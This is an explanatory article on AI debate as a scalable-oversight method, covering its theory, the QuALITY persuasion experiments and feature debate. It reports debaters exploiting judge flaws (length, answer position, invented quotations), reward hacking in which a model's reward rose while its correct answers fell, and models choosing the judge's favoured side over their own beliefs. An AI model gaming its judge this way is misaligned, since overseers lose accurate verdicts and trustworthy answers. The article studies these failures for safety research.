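# Does Truth Keep Its Advantage in AI Debate When Debaters Are Optimized to Persuade?

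## How AI debate works and why lying is supposed to be harder

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won. Training then rewards the winner. The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea.

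Developers train today's chatbots partly on ratings. People, or AI models standing in for them, score the outputs, and training pushes the system toward whatever scored well. This works as long as raters can tell good output from bad, which they often can even when they couldn't have produced it themselves. For example, someone who can't make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it did one. Ratings fail when an answer looks right but contains a flaw the rater can't see. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but someone would then have to judge whether each alleged flaw is real, and that may be just as hard. In debate, the first system responds to the criticism, the second replies, and they continue until the dispute is reduced to something a person can settle. Researchers call this kind of method "scalable oversight", meaning supervision that should keep working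 as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisor.

Debate is useful only if the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage. Researchers disagree about what happens to that advantage as debaters become very good at winning. Some expect it to grow, some think it depends on what the judge can check, and some think it disappears for certain false arguments that no opponent can refute.

### The game

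In its simplest version the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, on an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

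The two debaters are normally copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. This technique, called self-play, is also behind the strongest Go and chess programs. It keeps the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might get away with lies its opponent can't refute. The debate is there to train the model, so once training is done, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

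Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveler can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater gives up because they have nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

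The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies. The debaters in this exchange follow the one branch they think will decide the contest, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place. The judge of a debate is roughly like an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and can tell from the final score who won, without being able to evaluate the moves.

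So a single transcript proves little by itself. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players while at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the winner's answer is credible only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If Bob never thinks of expedited passports, for example, Alaska wins because he missed a relevant criticism.

### The central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not claim to have proved this, and they write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

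Lying is supposed to be harder in a debate because a lie has to fit with everything around it, while the opponent only has to find one place where it doesn't. The OpenAI team played an informal game in which two people could see a photo and the judge could not. Suppose the photo shows a cat. Alice says so and points to a spot she says is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is claiming it's a dog, can't admit that the spot is an eye, so he says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would be green above or below that narrow patch. Bob has to keep lying until they disagree about the color of a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal to the judge. In these games, the honest player usually won.

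If lying is harder in debate, the three researchers hope for three more things. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium, and the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures. Each of these hopes can fail even if lying is harder. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving conceded that there is no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements.

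The one machine experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs that could see the whole picture each claimed a digit, one true and one false, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and counted as the winner if any of them worked. However, the liar had to name its digit in advance, and without that rule the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. The programs also could not lie about a pixel, only choose misleading ones, so they had much less freedom to deceive than debaters using language would have.

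### What the theory promises

The more ambitious reason for hope comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual rough standard for a feasible algorithm. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because memory can be reused, PSPACE includes problems that could take a computer longer than the age of the universe to solve, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

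If the human judge is replaced with a polynomial-time algorithm H, then H working alone can settle only problems solvable in polynomial time. If one AI gives H an answer x to check, H can settle every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. This corresponds to ordinary training on ratings. When an opponent can reply with y, the first debater wins if there is some x such that H accepts for every possible y. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets H settle harder problems. By the theorem of Irving and colleagues, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

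Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are up to 2^20, or 1,048,576, and she says 82,026. The true count is 82,025, according to *Number of primes <= 2^n*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The rules also require Alice to state the count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total. At least one of them must therefore be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats.

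| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 1 to 262,144 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 16 | 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 17 | 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 | 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 halvings, Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge has done some addition and has only that number left to check, which is 3 times 3. Bob would have followed the extra prime wherever Alice hid it. If she had given the true count, her count for every half Bob disputed would have been right, and he would have lost.

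Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a judge could referee a dispute over the number of primes up to 2^200 in 200 rounds. No computer could count those primes, because the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100 steps, roughly the square root of the range.

The example stops resembling real life at that last figure, because Bob can't know which half is wrong unless he can do the count. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues say that the complexity results are analogies and that they don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Barnes told Filan that unbounded debaters are "a totally unreasonable assumption". A debater with limited computing power may be sure that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the error, which is the root of the problem of obfuscated arguments.

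The theorem also allows a suitable judge to be chosen for each problem. For counting primes, an algorithm that adds correctly and tests numbers for primality is a perfect judge. Human judges can't be matched to problems this way. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already liked its conclusion, and most disputes worth having can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Training rewards the verdict

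Training rewards a debater for winning the judge's verdict, whether or not its answer is right. If a certain phrasing, show of confidence or style of citation makes the judge more likely to side with the debater, training will reinforce it as readily as a sound argument. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge in a section heading that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a lie that sounded consistent. Irving and colleagues prefer to keep the debaters competing because they think a debater can win by exposing a lie.

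In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems for a weaker AI judge, with no critic present. The model's reward rose while its share of correct answers fell. In a debate, an opponent is supposed to prevent this by telling the judge what is wrong. But the opponent is trained for the same kind of reward, so it can learn to make false objections sound good. More optimization pressure, meaning stronger selection or training to win, makes debaters better at explaining true things, exposing false ones, and using tricks. Truth keeps its advantage only if the first two abilities improve faster than the third, and the experiments on more persuasive debaters test whether they do.

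### How researchers stage the test

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The expert defends the wrong answer exactly half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell true from false and the model learns only to sound truthful.

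Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a coin flip makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time, and a real assistant isn't wrong on purpose that often. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried, but warned that the coin flip probably explains part of the win. They therefore also ran "open" consultancy, where the expert picks the answer it will defend. Debate did not reliably beat their other baseline, in which the judge answers alone.

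Researchers also need debaters who are ahead of the judge, and until recently they had to create that gap artificially. Most often they have used information asymmetry, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used hard reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The 2018 digit game did the same with pixels. This makes for clean experiments, but it also gives the honest debater a strong advantage, because it can produce a quotation that the judge has every reason to trust. Superhuman AI may be ahead of us in other ways, such as following a longer chain of reasoning, and then there may be no quotation to produce. Irving raised this issue in Quanta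 Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

Who chooses the sides also matters. In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers, and nobody has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, because if both picked the right answer there would be no lie to refute. But a model may be bad at lying on instruction for reasons unrelated to whether truth is easier to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) defines lying as defending something you believe to be false. By that definition, a model that argues for a wrong answer it believes isn't lying, though a study that scores debates against an answer key will treat it as if it were. The 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues included a compromise called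 open debate, in which one debater defends whatever answer the model would have given unprompted and the other has to oppose it.

Proposer-critic debate is closer to how a developer might use the method. One AI proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, so neither AI has to argue for something it thinks is false. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the two compete for reward. The judge is polled eight times, and if six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers tried two prompts, one with an instruction that the critic attack only real flaws, but the reward for a successful false attack was the same under both.

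Full training is expensive, so many studies optimize debaters for persuasion with best-of-N sampling instead. The model writes N versions of an argument, and the debater uses the one that a scoring model rates most convincing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the strongest debaters chose from 16 versions, and the scoring model stood in for the judge because it had not seen the story either. Raising N increases the pressure by a known amount. If a debater draws ten times at random, with replacement, from a pool of 50 arguments, it has about an 18% chance of getting the best one, against 2% for a single draw. But best-of-N doesn't change the model. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which uses the method as an inexpensive trial run for training, points out that real training might find a trick that fools the judge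 on every question, and that picking among samples one question at a time can't show this.

### Three things that "it works" can mean

Studies of debate report several measures that are easy to confuse. The truth advantage is how much more often a debater wins when defending the correct answer than when defending an incorrect one. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is correct. Proposer accuracy is how often the AI being trained gives the correct answer, regardless of the verdict. These three measures require an answer key, but persuasiveness, which Khan and colleagues try to increase, is a debater's win rate averaged over both sides of each question and doesn't require one.

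When each debater is assigned the correct side half the time, truth advantage and judge accuracy are the same measurement on different scales. If the correct side wins 80% of debates between equal opponents, the incorrect side wins 20%, so the truth advantage is 60 points and judge accuracy is 80%. In general, accuracy is 50% plus half the advantage. Proposer accuracy doesn't affect either measure, because a coin flip decides whether the proposer gets the correct side.

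Once a proposer writes its own answers, the three come apart. Call its accuracy p, and suppose the judge accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The truth advantage is then a − b, while judge accuracy is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b), which depends on how often the proposer is right to begin with. Here is an invented case with 100 questions and two ways that training might turn out:

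| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60 points | 80% | 50% |
| Outcome A | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 30 points | 75% | 70% |
| Outcome B | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 80 points | 90% | 40% |

In outcome A, the proposer has become better at answering the questions and at making its wrong answers persuasive. It gives more right answers than before, but the judge is wrong more often and the advantage of truth has halved. In outcome B, the critic has improved and the proposer has become careless, so judge accuracy looks excellent but the answers are worse. A paper that reported only judge accuracy would favor B. Most people who wanted to use the system would choose A, though the number of wrong answers that get past the judge has risen from 10 to 18.

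Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the measure that matters most, because the point of training is the resulting model. It also argues that proposer accuracy can rise even if judge accuracy doesn't, because a judge who is often wrong can still teach the proposer if the verdicts favor correct answers on average. When they don't, stronger optimization makes the proposer less accurate. On ten programming problems with a judge but no critic, selecting more strongly for answers the judge favored made the proposer win more often but write correct programs less often.

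## The case that more persuasive debaters help the truth

Khan and colleagues built debaters of different strengths and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The stronger debaters defended wrong answers better than the weaker ones did, but their advantage was larger when they defended right answers. Judges became less accurate when the researchers similarly strengthened consultants, who argue without an opponent.

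If this pattern holds generally, a developer could train debaters to win without knowing the right answers, and truth's advantage would grow as the debaters became more skilled. This is a hopeful result, but most of the support for it comes from one experiment.

### The experiment

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only questions about science-fiction stories, which were about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) long. They kept a question only if every unhurried reader answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the story did. They then reduced each question's four answers to the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

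As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters could see the story. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time, with at most 150 words per argument. They made their case in the first round, attacked the opponent's case in the second and answered the attack in the third. Software labeled each quotation verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. A consultant also had three rounds, but with twice as many words in each, so that judges read about the same amount of text either way.

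The debaters came from four language models available in 2023: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Khan and colleagues strengthened them with best-of-N, using up to 32 drafts, and with critique-and-refinement. In the latter, another model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft argument, a scoring model picks the most useful one, and the debater rewrites its draft. Different combinations of models and methods produced 20 debaters.

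These 20 debaters played a tournament of 40 matches against opponents of similar standing, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A match covered 291 questions, and each debater argued both sides of every question, so neither could win by being assigned the easier answers. The researchers used this format, which they call cross-play because no debater meets a copy of itself, to measure persuasiveness. They measured judge accuracy in self-play, on 400 questions not used in the tournament.

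### Measuring the advantage with Elo ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into a chance of winning. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings E1 and E2, the chance that debater 1 wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1) / 400))

Khan and colleagues looked for the ratings that best predicted win rates in the tournament. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by its aggregate rating, which comes from its average win rate over both sides.

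With an answer key, they could also give each debater a correct rating, for the times it defended the right answer, and an incorrect rating, for the times it defended the wrong one. If debater 1 has the right answer, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect rating of 2 − correct rating of 1) / 400))

Suppose debater 1 has a correct rating of 250 and its opponent has an incorrect rating of 50. The gap is 200 points, so the side with the right answer should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%, of debates. That is a truth advantage of 52 percentage points. The expected win rate is 50% with no gap, 64% with a gap of 100, and 91% with a gap of 400.

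When a debater faces a copy of itself, the gap is simply the difference between its own two ratings, and the predicted win rate for the right answer is also the judge's accuracy. Here are two invented debaters:

| | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak debater | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Strong debater | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |

The strong debater is rated 100 points higher than the weak one at defending wrong answers and 200 points higher at defending right ones. The judge is therefore right more often when the strong debater argues against its own copy than when the weak one does. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in real debaters. Their claim is about evenly matched opponents, however. If the strong debater defends a wrong answer against the weak one, both have a rating of 50, and the wrong answer wins about half the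 time.

### What they found

In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers than wrong ones, and the gap grew with their aggregate rating. In self-play, judge accuracy also rose with aggregate rating. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the same debates. Neither model had helped choose the arguments, but both judged more accurately when the debaters were stronger. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater strength.

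The researchers also compared debate with consultancy, using one of their strongest debaters, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts:

| What the judge has | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% |

With no help, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than chance, so it evidently did not remember these stories from training. Reading a debate closed about 60% of the gap between chance and its accuracy with the whole story. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an Elo gap of about 200 points between the right and wrong sides, and 88% to a gap of about 350. The 89% for people comes from QuALITY's own readers on a wider set of hard questions, and Khan and colleagues think the true figure for the questions in their study is higher.

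The human judges were 21 paid readers who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, though the 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Their confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

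Anthony Fleming repeated the comparison on a small scale without selecting debaters for persuasiveness and found that debate was still effective. So the finding that the benefit of having an opponent grows with persuasiveness needs its own evidence.

### Why an opponent reverses the trend

A consultant defending a wrong answer quotes the passages that seem to support it and omits the rest. The judge can ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant offers none, there may be none or the consultant may be hiding it. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. A more skilled consultant is better at choosing quotations and dodging questions, so the judge does worse.

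If a debater leaves out a relevant passage, an opponent who has read the same story can quote it. Skill at finding quotations helps both debaters support their own answer and undermine the other's, and the debater with the right answer should have more useful quotations to find.

An opponent's silence is also informative, because a capable opponent would probably have contradicted a false claim. Michael and colleagues use this to explain why, in their experiment with human debaters, judges learned less from consultants than from debaters even though consultants quoted more of the story per round. Debates also ended sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average against 4 for consultancies, though judges could continue either for as long as they liked for a small score penalty.

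Part of the contrast between debate and consultancy is arithmetic, though. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. If the judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, accuracy can be at most 60%, which happens when the judge accepts every right answer and 80% of the wrong ones. If the judge always believes the consultant, accuracy is exactly 50%. Any consultant that becomes persuasive enough will therefore push the judge back to the accuracy of guessing, and Khan and colleagues added that end point to their data when they fitted a line to the consultancy results. Debate doesn't have this limit, because two equal debaters each win half their debates however persuasive they are. The rise in accuracy with debate is the more informative result, since accuracy with consultancy was bound to fall eventually.

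The model judge seems to have been close to the consultancy limit already. Julian Michael, who led the human debate experiment, said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time and was "way too exploitable". An accuracy of 54% is consistent with this, since a judge who accepted 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones would score exactly that. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael's group used a judge with better-calibrated confidence. Debate was again the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

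### When the debaters are people

Language models in 2023 were poor debaters, so Michael and colleagues hired skilled human debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The participants took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also ran the same set-up with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, again with human judges.

| Who argues | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
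|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

Replacing GPT-4 with people as debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern among language models.

GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, which explains the consultancy figures. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. People arguing for wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already come up, compared with 3% for people, and judges thought it engaged much less with the other side's arguments.

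This is weaker evidence for a trend than it looks. The 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from either human one. The researchers also added the consultancies and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the project, while the pool of participants was changing. And university debaters differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides persuasiveness.

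The causes of the wrong verdicts are more encouraging. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use evidence available in the story. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 67% of the wrong verdicts in their debates between language models. A better honest debater would not make this mistake, but in consultancy the most common error was the judge failing to get evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant makes that worse.

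Michael and colleagues point out that a better dishonest debater would also make fewer mistakes. They add that their debaters might have missed a dishonest strategy strong enough to break debate. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because a reader would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. They think the way to find out is to optimize the debaters much harder.

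### Arguing against one's own beliefs

An answer key shows which side is right, but not which side a debater believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted debates by what the debater believed. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each one five times, then again in different words. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently after the rewording, which left 145. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

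All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Debaters may instead do better on the side they believe because the judge already shares their beliefs. For any given question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs strongly influenced those choices. Language models learn from similar data and often share opinions. If the judge tended to agree with the debaters to begin with, each debater would do better on the side it believed even if truthful arguments were no easier to make.

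A second test supports the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare pairs of individual arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it. GPT-5 generally preferred the argument against the debater's view, rating it clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If sincerity made arguments better, GPT-5 should have preferred the argument for the debater's view. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and lead to more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI.

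Even when the models could choose which side to defend, they often chose the judge's side over the one they believed. The researchers tested this before some of the debates by describing the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, then asking the model which side it wanted. This matters for the original version of debate, in which debaters choose their own answers and may prefer the one the judge already likes.

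### Better persuaders or just better models?

The underlying language model was the strongest predictor of a debater's persuasiveness in the tournament. Khan and colleagues set plain Claude 2.1's rating at zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts was rated −60, a 201-point gap that corresponds to a 76% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo. Letting Claude 2.1 choose from four drafts instead of using its first raised its rating by 79 points, enough to win 61% of the time against the plain version. Even with 16 drafts to choose from, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo won only 42% of its debates against plain Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 Turbo was judging.

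So most of the variation in persuasiveness reflects differences in general ability. It isn't surprising that a judge learns more from two GPT-4 Turbos than from two GPT-3.5 Turbos, since the better model understands the story and explains itself better. But a developer who wants to train debaters needs to know whether the judge becomes more accurate when the model stays the same and the pressure to win increases.

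When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, judge accuracy in debate still rose with the debaters' win rate. The rise was clearest when GPT-4 Turbo both chose the drafts and judged the debates. When the base version of GPT-4 chose the drafts instead, accuracy was lower and the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. It is reassuring that selecting directly for what the judge liked did not make accuracy collapse, but the trend depends on which model chooses the drafts.

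The experiments also tested a narrow range of optimization pressure, covering only the low end for a single model. GPT-4 Turbo stopped improving at around 16 drafts, and its best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions almost tied when they debated each other. Khan and colleagues think the extra randomness they used to get 32 different drafts may have been too much.

There is even less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 16, and people judged less accurately with them than with GPT-4 Turbo. That fits the trend, but the three debaters use different language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of optimization. The two weaker debaters also did about equally well with people, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. The researchers conclude that people and language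 models differ in what persuades them.

Seven smaller experiments with GPT-4 models preceded the main human experiment, and the first used no selection for persuasion. Across all eight experiments, people who read finished debates were between 86% and 92% accurate. The questions changed each time, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but these results don't show that selecting for persuasion made human judges more accurate.

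### What it took to win

A debater could win in this experiment by finding good quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and best-of-N increased the number further. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the human judges who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

The researchers tested how much the quotations mattered by removing either the quotations or the arguments from the debate. Without quotations, the model judge was less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. With only quotations, the judge was more accurate than with both. So the free-form arguments, where most of what people ordinarily call persuasion happens, helped the wrong side more than the right one. In this experiment, being more persuasive mostly meant being better at producing evidence that the judge could trust.

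Khan and colleagues had also removed several ways of winning that have nothing to do with being right. Their model judge rated longer arguments higher in an early tournament, so they imposed strict word limits. It favored answers in certain positions, so they ran every verdict twice with the answers swapped. It also gave invented quotations as much weight as real ones until they rewrote its instructions. Exploiting any of these flaws, a form of judge hacking, would have raised persuasiveness without raising accuracy. The trend they report is what remained after they had found and corrected for these flaws by hand. Anyone training debaters against a judge would have to do the same, and the training would reward debaters for exploiting any flaw that was missed.

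The researchers acknowledge that their method depends heavily on verified quotations. Without these quotations, they write, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its wrong answer is right, and the judge could not detect it. They expect useful versions of debate to need some equivalent, such as trusted sources, simulations or experimental data. They also point out that stronger models may know things that no tool can easily check.

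Their second limit is that every debater had already been trained in ways that encourage honesty. These models often gave up when assigned the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because its stories contain enough misleading passages to argue from. If a debater concedes whenever it is wrong, the judge can be right every time, but the experiment doesn't test debate. Honesty training could also explain some of the main result. If that training had affected GPT-4 Turbo more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo would show a larger gap between its correct and incorrect ratings even if truth were no easier to defend. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are trying to deceive.

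Their last main limit is that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story. GPT-4 Turbo was both the strongest debater and the main judge, so no debater reasoned better than the judge it was trying to convince. When the same team tried debate without a hidden text, it generally didn't help. Stronger debaters also seem harder to supervise when their advantage is in ability rather than information. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best for any given difference in Elo rating between overseer and AI, but every method, including debate, did worse as the AI grew stronger.

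People have done better with debate than with consultancy on other subjects, including claims about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) and little-known technologies (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). But those results concern the benefit of having an opponent rather than of more persuasive debaters. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, acknowledged after publication that they had tested the link between debater rating and judge accuracy only on QuALITY, and said he would like to see others try it elsewhere.

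### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

One reader had expected "persuasive" in the paper's title to mean that the researchers had trained their debaters directly against the judge, and thought the results would generalize much less because they hadn't. Valentine replied that it meant a higher win rate, as it would in any debate. He thought that best-of-N, with the judge's own model doing the scoring, was a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training" (reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success). But he agreed that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider spread of ratings. Another reply called best-of-N a very good approximation, but worried that "persuasiveness" might be the wrong word.

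"Persuasive" is a fair label for a high win rate, but debaters can win by judge hacking as well as by presenting good evidence. In the QuALITY debates, which had word limits and verified quotations, good evidence worked better. The rating alone would not show if judge hacking began to work better.

Best-of-N is a poor substitute for training when tricks are rare. Suppose a model produces a trick that fools the judge in one of every 10,000 arguments. It has about a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 drafts, so it would almost never appear in an experiment like this one. In a training run of 100,000 arguments, it would appear about ten times, and each win would make the model a little more likely to use it again.

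Valentine said he wouldn't be surprised if skilled human debaters who knew their judge was a language model found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He didn't think this would count heavily against debate, because the language models of the time were much more vulnerable to such attacks than people.

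## The case that the advantage depends on what the judge can check

Judges in the QuALITY debates couldn't read the story, but they knew that every verified quotation was real. Some researchers think this explains most of the result. In their view, truth has an advantage when the judge can check the facts that decide the dispute and has time to hear them. More persuasive debaters help under those conditions and may have no effect otherwise.

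### A debate about facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked which questions an honest debater can expect to win if both sides play perfectly. They studied a simplified game that they call feature debate:

1. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all the values.
2. The question asks for a quantity that depends on some of the features. Each debater names a value for it, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.
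3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge learns 2N features.
4. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is. After the debate, the judge's estimate is the average answer across the worlds that still fit.
5. A debater's score is the opponent's distance from that estimate minus its own distance.

The debaters never lie about a feature in this game. The judge can check one feature per debate, so a debater who lied would lose once the opponent pointed it out. The debaters can only choose which facts to reveal, and the judge doesn't consider why they chose them.

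The honest debater wins if the answer depends on N features or fewer, because they have enough turns to reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. With even one more feature, the result can be completely wrong.

For example, suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and the judge thinks each part has a 50% chance of working. All ten do work. Alice says so, and Bob says the machine is broken. Bob has no broken part to show, so he spends his turns on irrelevant features such as the machine's color.

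| Rounds | Working parts Alice can show | Judge's estimate that the machine works | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | Alice |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | Tie |
| 8 | 8 | 25% | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | Bob |

If one part were broken, Bob would be right and could prove it in a single round. So the honest debater has a large advantage when the machine is broken, but needs ten rounds when it works, because then the honest debater, rather than the liar, has to be right about every part.

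In an ordinary debate, Alice could say that all ten parts work and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't. If he named one that did work, the judge could check it, and Alice would win quickly. Feature debate has no such general claims, which Kovařík and Carey think are probably critical to debate's success. This shortcut depends on the judge being able to check whichever part Bob names.

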